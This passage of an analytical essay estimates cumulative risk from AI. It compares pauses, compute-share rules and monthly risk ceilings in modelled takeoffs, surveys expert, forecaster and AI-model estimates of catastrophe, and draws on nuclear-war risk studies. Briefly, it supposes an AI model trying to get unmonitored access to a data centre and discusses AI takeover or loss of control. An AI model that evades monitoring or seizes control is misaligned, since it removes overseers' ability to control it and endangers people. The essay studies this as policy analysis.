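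He proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek a global agreement. He does not want development to stop. In Gan's scenario, slowing down can work about as well as stopping. If a regulator holds capability research at 7.7 per cent of computing power and requires 25 per cent for safety research, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the total falls to 16 per cent. All of that reduction comes from the safety research. If the research achieves nothing, the same slowdown raises the total from 75 to 80 per cent.

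Gan's formulas also show how much Amodei's second year would reduce the total risk. Extending the early pause with extra safety research from one year to two cuts the total from 15 to 3 per cent, or from 56 to 39 per cent if research is a quarter as productive. No pause, however long, brings the total below about 1 per cent, because the systems already running carry some hazard during the pause.

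In a second essay, at the end of November, Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He does not believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei says AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. The same objection applies to the extra year or two, though it may well be enough. Amodei gives no rate at which alignment research reduces the danger, and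 Lifland has no measurement to counter him.

### A limit of 1 per cent a month

A regulator could limit risk and let companies go as fast as they safely can. The AI Futures Project considers this the best form of regulation in principle. Third-party assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk that each company will create over the coming period, and the government would average their estimates. Each company would have to keep its average below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month. It could do this by slowing down, choosing safer designs, monitoring its systems more closely or withdrawing a model that misbehaves.

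The 1 per cent comes from the group's worked example, in which the regime lowers the total from 75 to around 40 per cent with three companies at the frontier. It calls the resulting average "roughly 1% per month" for each company, but does not state how many months it divided by. A total of 40 per cent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511, which can be shared out over two plausible periods:

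| Length of the takeoff | Monthly rate per company that gives a 40% total | Total if all three companies run at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.95% | 42% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 60% |

A full-speed takeoff of 18 months fits the group's figure well. But a regime that used a year of delay would stretch the takeoff to 30 months, and a risk of 1 per cent a month would then give a total well above 40 per cent. The group also expects less danger early on, so it would set the ceiling for any one month above the average monthly risk.

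If three AI companies met aviation's standard of one in a billion per hour for 30 months, they would create a total risk of about one in 15,000. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own limit is far higher, but thinks companies might still struggle to meet it when new systems arrive so quickly. The companies would need plans ready for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model caught trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre.

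Limiting the monthly risk does not necessarily reduce the total much. Gan models a combined ceiling of 0.0492 a month for the three companies, about 1.6 per cent each. At full speed, the hazard reaches this ceiling in month 13.1. The companies then slow down just enough to stay below it and move the spare computing power to safety research. This causes a year's delay, as the early pause does, but leaves a total risk of 64.5 per cent. The next table compares this ceiling with two other rules, each adjusted to cause exactly a year's delay.

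| Rule | Gan's scenario | Safety research half as productive | Productivity triples over the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pause with extra safety research | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Fixed minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 12% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 96% | 10% |

(The pause leaves 20 per cent here, compared with 15 earlier, because the company resumes with its full research share and more computing power than it had before.)

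The ceiling has the widest range because it puts nearly all of the delay near the end. If safety research is weak, companies spend many extra months running dangerous systems and learn little. But if stronger models make safety research much more productive, those late months become the most useful. The AI Futures Project assumes something like this when it objects that fixed shares add most of their extra time at low capability levels, "the opposite of what we want". Gan's results support the objection only if late research is much better than early research.

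The ceiling also does badly because Gan's companies wait until it binds to build up safety knowledge, although they could have started earlier. The policy could realistically go wrong this way, since the AI Futures Project concedes that short-term risk assessments may give companies too little reason to fund long-run alignment research.

### Why a ceiling and a deadline conflict

A government that slows its own companies will probably also want to limit the delay, so that a foreign rival does not overtake them. Gan shows that the government may be unable to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline, because nobody knows how productive safety research is.

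Without any safety knowledge, the final system in his scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To comply, the company has to halve that hazard 5.8 times. Even with all of its computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. The company can therefore comply only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value. (The 57s have nothing to do with each other.)

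If research turns out half as productive as Gan's fit, the government would have to break one of the promises. By his formula, it would have to raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month, or 2.7 per cent per company, or accept at least 16 months of delay. At a quarter of the productivity, the ceiling would have to rise to 0.48 a month, which is hardly a limit. Rules that fix how companies use their computing power would keep the delay the same whatever safety researchers discover, but the risk would then depend on their discoveries.

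A productivity of 0.57 times the fitted value is necessary but may not be enough, since a company that put everything into safety would never build the final system. Gan considers a plan in which the company spends a year on safety research alone while its computing power grows fourfold. It can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The company can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan does not know whether any plan works.

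At a productivity of 0.69, the total risk is 8 per cent, but customers get no service from the company for 30 months. Over five years, they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have had at full speed. A government that could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could choose a plan with 7.5 months of initial learning and a five-year loss of 4.1 per cent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce customers' losses considerably, even if it didn't make the research more productive. But if half of early knowledge becomes useless by the end, learning first requires a productivity of 1.07, which is above the fitted value.

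The conflict is more severe the more dangerous one thinks the takeoff is. When Gan lowers the full-speed total to 25, 10 or 5 per cent, the required productivities remain 0.57 and 0.69, but only because he tightens the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed total is 10 per cent and the ceiling stays at 0.0492 a month, the final system's risk starts at only about four times the ceiling, and the minimum productivity falls to about 0.2. Someone with a moderate estimate of the risk can therefore consider a limit of 1 or 2 per cent a month quite practical, while someone who accepts the 75 per cent total should doubt that companies can meet it in time.

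### Assessors, rivals and spare chips

A risk ceiling works only if people can estimate the risk, and nobody has shown that they can do so to within a percentage point. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing assessment of AI companies contains no numerical risk estimates. Companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. If each company's true risk were 3 per cent a month when assessors put it at 1 per cent, the total risk from three companies over 30 months would be 94 per cent. Assessors could not learn of the error from experience in time, because ruling out a monthly risk above 1 per cent takes 299 company-months without a catastrophe, or more than eight years with three companies.

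The group proposes starting with rules that auditors can check, such as minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, and developing risk assessment at the same time. These rules apply equally to every company, and breaches are easier to prove. The order is sensible, but the regime the group likes best would arrive last, perhaps after much of an eighteen-month takeoff had passed.

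Foreign rivals limit how long a slowdown can last. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers rely partly on copying American models and methods. The United States could speed up again if China came close. The group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so if they raced ahead, China could soon have the same systems. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security might lengthen the lead. This argument supports a delay of about a year, but not the many years that Lifland thinks the problem needs, which is why he puts so much weight on an agreement with China.

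A pause can also leave companies with a stockpile of unused computing power. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder", since it could fuel a very fast takeoff once an international agreement broke down. In Gan's model, the stockpile can lower the total risk. If safety research achieves nothing and a company pauses for a year at the start, it later moves through the dangerous levels more quickly, and the total falls from 75 to 70 per cent. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total instead. But Gan assumes that rushing does not make each advance more dangerous. If it does, the burst of progress after a pause could add more risk than the pause removed. A government could prevent the burst by also limiting capability research after the pause, but it would have to keep enforcing that limit when the pressure to catch up was strongest.

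Risk accumulates even under a perfectly enforced monthly limit. Three companies that spent 30 months exactly at Gan's ceiling would reach a total risk of 77.2 per cent, slightly more than with no regulation. This is an upper bound, because companies would normally spend much of that time well below the ceiling. Gan suggests that a government could instead set a budget for cumulative hazard, which would limit the total directly. A budget of 0.105, for example, would hold it to 10 per cent. But a company that used up its budget halfway through would have to switch off the systems it was already running as well as halt development.

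## What experts and forecasters estimate

A budget for cumulative hazard is only as reliable as the estimate of danger it uses, and most expert panels give totals far below the 75 per cent in Gan's main scenario. The most detailed recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the ninth round of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month, and also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.

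In this round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked panel members how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave forecasts for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and rapid progress, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The middle row of the table shows their forecasts without either assumption, which appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

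| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk is more than twelve times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress by 2030, and roughly five times higher by 2050 and 2100. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right only for the two later dates. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

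The median expert on the panel gives a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, which might not be soon enough for the rapid scenario.

### Working back to a yearly hazard

None of these totals is a yearly figure, but any two of them give an average hazard for the years between. If P₁ is the total probability by the earlier date and P₂ the total by the later one, then

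implied hazard = ln[(1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)] / number of years between them

With rapid progress, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 99 per cent in 2030 to 95 per cent in 2050. The natural logarithm of 99/95 is 0.041, and dividing that by 20 years gives an average hazard of about 0.21 per cent a year. For the period before 2030, the calculation starts from a 100 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in mid-2026.

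| Implied hazard per year | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| No assumption | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The bottom row shows no peak in hazard near human-level AI. In the rapid scenario, AI reaches that level by 2030, so a curve like Gan's would put most of the hazard before then. In the 10 per cent version of his model, the whole cumulative hazard of 0.105 falls within eighteen months. The panel's medians also reach 10 per cent, but less than a tenth of the hazard comes by 2030 and about half comes after 2050.

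It does not follow that the typical expert expects a steady danger, because the median for each date can come from a different person. Here are three invented forecasters whose medians match the panel's:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Forecaster B | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Forecaster C | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A thinks all the risk comes by 2030, B thinks nearly all of it comes after 2050, and C thinks none of it comes before 2030. None of them expects anything like the smooth curve that the medians form.

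A median also does not show how high the highest answers are. If 60 per cent of a panel say 1 per cent and the rest say 25 per cent, the median is 1 per cent but the mean is 10.6 per cent. Someone who thinks each member is equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason that one should average the totals when the yearly rate is unknown. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced the panel, attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

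Long intervals can also hide a peak in the yearly hazard. In the rapid scenario, the hazard between 2030 and 2050 adds up to 0.041. If it all fell within eighteen months, the rate during those months would be 2.7 per cent a year, about 13 times the 20-year average, but the totals for 2030 and 2050 would be the same.

Even forecasts for single years would look flat if forecasters did not know when the peak will come. Someone who is sure that a 5 per cent risk will fall entirely within one year, but thinks any of the next twenty equally likely, would forecast 0.25 per cent for each year. Such uncertainty probably flattens the panel's middle row. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, in 2050 if it arrives this century. Uncertainty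 about the date explains less in the rapid scenario, which assumes human-level AI by 2030. A flat curve there would require a forecaster to think that the danger lasts for decades after human-level AI arrives, or to be unsure how long the danger takes to appear.

The panel's event also differs from a loss of control, because a takeover that left most people alive would not count. If AI systems took over in 2030 and most of the deaths came in 2033, the catastrophe would count towards the second period.

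The size of the early total is harder to explain away than the shape of the curve. The median expert's figure is 1 per cent by 2030, even if AI has matched the best humans by then, and that total is the same however the hazard is spread within the first period. Someone could accept both that figure and the 75 per cent in Gan's scenario only if they think a loss of control usually comes years before mass deaths or does not lead to them.

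### What AI models forecast

The institute now asks AI models similar questions. On 10 September 2026 it asked four of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5, to estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe. Their median estimate was 0.01 per cent within twelve months, 0.47 per cent by 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100.

These forecasts imply that the yearly hazard rises and then falls. It starts at 0.01 per cent, averages 0.14 per cent over the rest of the period to 2030 and 0.29 per cent from 2030 to 2050, then falls back to 0.14 per cent. The models' forecasts might not have shown this curve if the institute had not asked about the next twelve months. The earliest date its human experts gave was 2030, so their forecasts would not show a similar rise.

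The models' total for 2050 is three times that of the human experts, though individual models range from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. As a reason to take the models seriously, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the benchmark can score a forecast only once the outcome is known, and no forecast of global catastrophe has yet had an outcome that would show how well the models predict such events. The models have also learned from human writing about AI risk, so their forecasts are not an independent check on what people believe.

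### Lower thresholds give higher totals

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group at MIT and the University of Queensland, reached much more alarming figures. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and then revise their answers. The technology news site IDM reports that the study ran for three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that if AI development continues on its present course, 18 of the 24 risks are each more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives the two highest probabilities as 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, and 21 per cent for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

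The experts also estimated the risks if companies and governments adopted reasonable, cost-effective safeguards. Every estimate fell, but all 24 stayed above 5 per cent, and five of them above 10 per cent.

The institute's panel gives AI only a 0.3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, far below the Delphi experts' estimate, but the two groups were asked about different events. The institute's threshold is about 800 million deaths. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm of similar gravity, such as the collapse of democracy across the world. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told the experts to go by the most severe type of harm, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

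The institute's panel gives estimates similar to the Delphi figures when the threshold is lower. The institute asked for the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. If such an event happens, the experts think there is a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying 62 per cent by a quarter gives 15.5 per cent by 2031, well within the range of the Delphi figures. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from their different definitions of a catastrophe.

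GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the Delphi study, includes the researchers' warning against putting the study's 18 risks through the survival formula. The categories overlap, so one attack on a power grid by a misaligned system could belong to several of them. If each risk had a probability of exactly 10 per cent and all were independent, the formula would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. But if every category described the same possible events, the total could be as low as the largest single figure, 21.5 per cent.

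Both studies collected estimates of total risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is unusual in collecting yearly estimates, from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year. This rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, the total probability is 3 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher one.

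Questions in this form are much more useful for estimating cumulative risk because they give a hazard rate for each level of capability, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's δ(A), separately from that level's arrival date. A similar survey about loss of control could collect estimates of the monthly hazard with an Automated Coder in use and with top-expert-dominating AI in use. The ratio of the two estimates would show whether experts expect anything like Gan's steep rise.

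### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts reports that the median participant gave at least a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and that between a third and a half of participants gave at least 10 per cent. Disempowerment could include a takeover that left people alive.

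IFLScience quotes the researchers as finding that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance above 10 per cent, depending on how they were asked. When respondents were asked more neutrally how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humans, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as an example.

This variation may explain why people quote different medians from the same group. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the median among researchers in the AI Impacts surveys is about 10 per cent. If 51.4 per cent of respondents to one version of the question answered above 10 per cent, the median for that version must be above 10 per cent, though the usual headline figure is 5 per cent.

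The typical answer was 5 per cent whether the question had no time limit or covered only the next hundred years. Many respondents probably chose a number that felt suitably small without thinking much about how long the exposure would last, rather than believing that almost all the danger falls within the first century. This makes it hard to work back to a yearly hazard. A total of 5 per cent implies about 0.05 per cent a year over a century but 0.5 per cent a year over a decade, and respondents might have said 5 per cent for the decade too.

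Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. About one in seven of those invited took part. Response rates were similar across most groups of researchers, but this doesn't show how many others declined for Dietterich's reason. His objection probably explains part of the result but is unlikely to explain most of it, because the share of worried researchers was only moderately lower when they were asked about good and bad outcomes in general.

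A smaller survey suggests that opinion has not changed much since 2023. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Even if the sample were random, its margin of error would be about ten percentage points, too large to detect a moderate rise or fall. Many respondents were also thinking of something other than a loss of control, since 37.9 per cent named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years.

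The same researchers were fairly hopeful about AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 per cent expected it to be good for humanity in the long run and 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad. Almost two thirds also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These views are compatible, since someone who expects a 90 per cent chance of great benefits and a 10 per cent chance of disaster can be both hopeful and worried.

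The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used a definition much closer to loss of control. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, between 60 and 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group declined to give a figure because they thought too little was known.

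### Personal estimates

In September 2026 public attention turned to p(doom), AI researchers' shorthand for their personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Because he specified both an event and a period, his estimate can be converted to an average hazard of at least 1 per cent a year.

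Most other well-known estimates lack a date. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. In 2025 Amodei told Axios that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute later described his estimate as a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. A 25 per cent chance implies a hazard of 2.9 per cent a year if spread over ten years, and just under 1 per cent a year if spread over thirty.

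Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, expects that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. He is much less certain about the consequences, saying that most people "could die" if that happens. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano also sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That phrase could mean 1 per cent or 20 per cent, so his warning cannot go into the table below.

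| Who | Event | Stated total | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFLScience on the AI Impacts survey, typical answer | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% within 100 years | 0.05% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | More than 10% of people die | 2% by 2050 | 0.08% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI models | At least 10% of people die | 6% by 2050 | 0.25% |
| Hubinger, in Axios | Human extinction | Over 10% within ten years | Over 1% |
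| Chalmers professors, in Omni | Extinction or severe loss of control | 60–80% before 2050 | 4–7% |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities only | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | 21.5% in five years | 4.8% |

The highest rate is more than a hundred times the lowest. The Delphi study is at the bottom because of its lower threshold, but differences in definition don't explain the whole range. Hubinger's implied hazard is at least twelve times as high as that of the institute's panel, even though his event is stricter, since it requires everyone to die.

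Two estimates from earlier work imply very different yearly hazards. Carlsmith's revised total of more than 10 per cent by 2070 implies just over 0.2 per cent a year. The AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 per cent implies an average hazard rate of 0.92 a year, though only for the eighteen months of the takeoff.

### The objection that the numbers have no data behind them

Amanda Shendruk, who writes the data newsletter Not-Ship, thinks people should ignore all such figures. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of flights, but AI has never caused human extinction, so there are no past cases to count. She quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that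 would make their hunches better than anyone else's. She says that when a famous researcher gives a number, people are trusting the researcher's reputation rather than a method.

Shendruk thinks surveying more people does not help, because combining their answers only turns many baseless numbers into one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and forecasters estimated risks to humanity. In nearly every group, answers for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from zero to about 75 per cent. The highest group median, 4.75 per cent, came from experts on existential risk in general.

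She is right that no one has measured the risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. A larger panel can cancel out individual errors, but it cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares. There is also good reason to distrust the decimal places, since the difference between 4.75 and 5 per cent means nothing when individual answers are 75 percentage points apart.

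The usual reply is that decisions about AI require some view of the risk, even if no one states a number. A government that lets companies proceed at full speed instead of halting them is acting as if the danger were small or unavoidable. Stating a probability at least lets other people see that assumption and argue with it. A lack of data is also not evidence that the risk is low, so someone who dismisses Hubinger's 10 per cent as baseless has no better basis for saying 0.1 per cent. Axios adds that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, although the public hears it as an alarm.

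This reply justifies making estimates, but it does not show that they are very informative, and the surveys give mixed evidence on that. Experts sensibly give lower probabilities to larger events. The institute's panel gives 62 per cent for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and 2 per cent for one that kills a tenth of humanity. Experts also give higher figures when they assume faster progress. But the time limit barely affected the answers of respondents to the AI Impacts survey, and any calculation of cumulative risk depends on time. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how experts rank events by likelihood than of the danger in any particular year.

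A small change in a quotation can mislead as much as a poor estimate. Shendruk at one point restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030". If Hubinger had meant 2030, his forecast would imply a hazard of about 2.4 per cent a year, more than double the rate his own wording implies.

She also argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as fraud and accidents with self-driving cars, and that people in the industry benefit from this. That may be a good reason for journalists to cover the subject differently, but it has no bearing on whether 10 per cent is too high or too low.

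### The record on AI progress

Experts have a poor record of predicting how fast AI improves, which is easier to check than their estimates of risk. Shendruk quotes the 2023 AI Impacts survey as acknowledging signs that "these experts are not accurate forecasters" across the range of their questions. Their answers have also been unstable. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved by only about a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, it moved 13 years closer, and the date for full automation of all occupations moved 48 years closer.

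People should change their forecasts when they learn something, so a revision doesn't necessarily mean the earlier forecast failed. But other evidence suggests that experts have been too slow to revise. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

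If the panel underestimated AI progress, its risk estimates would be too low as well. In the rapid scenario, the median expert's probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent by 2030 instead of 0.3 per cent, and 5 per cent by 2050 instead of 2 per cent. Correcting the dates could therefore double or triple the panel's estimates, but they would still be far below those of Hubinger and the Chalmers professors, who must disagree with the panel mostly about what happens once powerful AI exists.

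Experts' poor record of forecasting AI progress is weak evidence of whether their risk estimates are too high or too low. Those who expected AI to improve slowly may also have underestimated how much harm it would do, or they may have overestimated how much harm a system of a given ability can cause.

The catastrophe forecasts will be hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 10 per cent. If no catastrophe happens by then, the result favours the first by a ratio of 99.7 to 90, or about 1.1 to 1. Someone who initially thought them equally likely to be right would then give the first a 53 per cent chance of being right.

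Forecasts of less extreme events can be checked sooner, provided that forecasters define the events carefully. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25 per cent chance that a major government would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute did not count this, because its question was about initial releases and the models were already out.

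## What the records of other dangers can show

There has never been a full-scale nuclear war, but analysts have tried to estimate its yearly probability from events that did happen. They divide the path to war into steps, count how often the early steps have occurred, and estimate how likely each step is to lead to the next. The arithmetic is the same as in Carlsmith's chain of premises, except that some of the early numbers come from records.

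### One crisis in 66 years

The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman published an estimate of this kind in 2008. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, describes its four steps: an event that could start a crisis over Cuba, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. A news report, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), gives his numbers for the first three. Events that could start a crisis occur at a rate of 6 per cent a year, a third of them lead to a major crisis, and 10 to 50 per cent of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a rate of nuclear use of 0.2 to 1 per cent a year. Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of nuclear war.

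The last of those numbers is the hardest to estimate. In a later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman recalls its range as 1 to 50 per cent, which would lower the low end of the product to 0.02 per cent. He takes a simpler approach there, counting 66 years of nuclear deterrence from 1955. He argues that a rate of 10 per cent a year is probably too high for the world to have lasted that long. A rate of 0.1 per cent is probably too low, because current policies could then continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. At one major crisis every 66 years, the world would face about fifteen like the Cuban missile crisis, and he doubts it would survive them all. He settles on 1 per cent, with a range from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent.

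| Chance of nuclear war each year | Total over an 85-year lifetime | Chance of 66 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 94% |
| 0.33% | 25% | 80% |
| 1% | 57% | 52% |
| 3% | 92% | 13% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Hellman's lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Kennedy's odds give a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent and Bundy's give 0.015 per cent. Hellman has good reason to think the danger was greater than Bundy believed, although the evidence doesn't show how much greater. The Americans did not know that the Soviet submarines they were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield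 nuclear weapons.

He wants analysts to study near misses as well as disasters, and uses Concorde as an example. The supersonic airliner had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst, the debris ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Before then, its tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. Anyone who examined how often tyres failed and how often the failures pierced a tank could have seen the danger before the crash.

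Putting a probability on a near miss is much harder when the next step is a human decision. Hellman suggests that one of the Soviet submarines had about a 25 per cent chance of using its nuclear torpedo, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to, but two officers are a very small sample. In another chapter of the same book, Andrew Bennett adds that any list of close calls is biased and incomplete because governments keep some of them secret. He thinks a better list could help set a lower bound on the risk but could not give a precise estimate.

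### A model built on false alarms

More data exist for one route to war, in which leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch missiles in response. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler model this route for the United States and Russia in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). From 1977 to 1983, American sensors produced between 43 and 255 alarms a year that officers had to investigate. In some years none of these alarms went further, and in others two reached the next level, which normally requires a second type of sensor to confirm the first.

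Only a convincing warning at that level should reach the president, and none is known to have done so. The only known Russian case was in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like a missile launched from a submarine and Russian leaders considered whether to respond.

To get a yearly rate, the researchers multiply the frequency of each type of alarm by the chance that every safeguard against it fails, then add the results. They assume that safeguards are weaker in a crisis, when an unexplained signal from one type of sensor might be enough. They put the chance of a crisis at between zero and 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 per cent.

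No leader has ever launched missiles because of a false alarm, so the researchers had to estimate the chance of a launch from cases in which none happened. They start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on those cases. After n cases, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). If the Norwegian rocket is the only case, the rule gives a one-in-three chance of a launch the next time, which reflects the starting assumption more than the evidence. They use the same rule for the chance that an alarm reaches the leaders at all. Oddly, if alarms were rarer, officers would have dismissed fewer of them, so the estimated chance that any one alarm gets through would rise and cancel part of the benefit of having fewer alarms.

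The median estimate is 0.9 per cent a year and the mean is 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 per cent. Over fifty years, a constant 0.9 per cent a year gives a total probability of 36 per cent, and the ends of the range give 1 and 97 per cent. The median is close to Hellman's figure, but this is weak confirmation, because the researchers took their crisis rate from him and he was estimating the risk of nuclear war from all causes.

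### What the years without nuclear war establish

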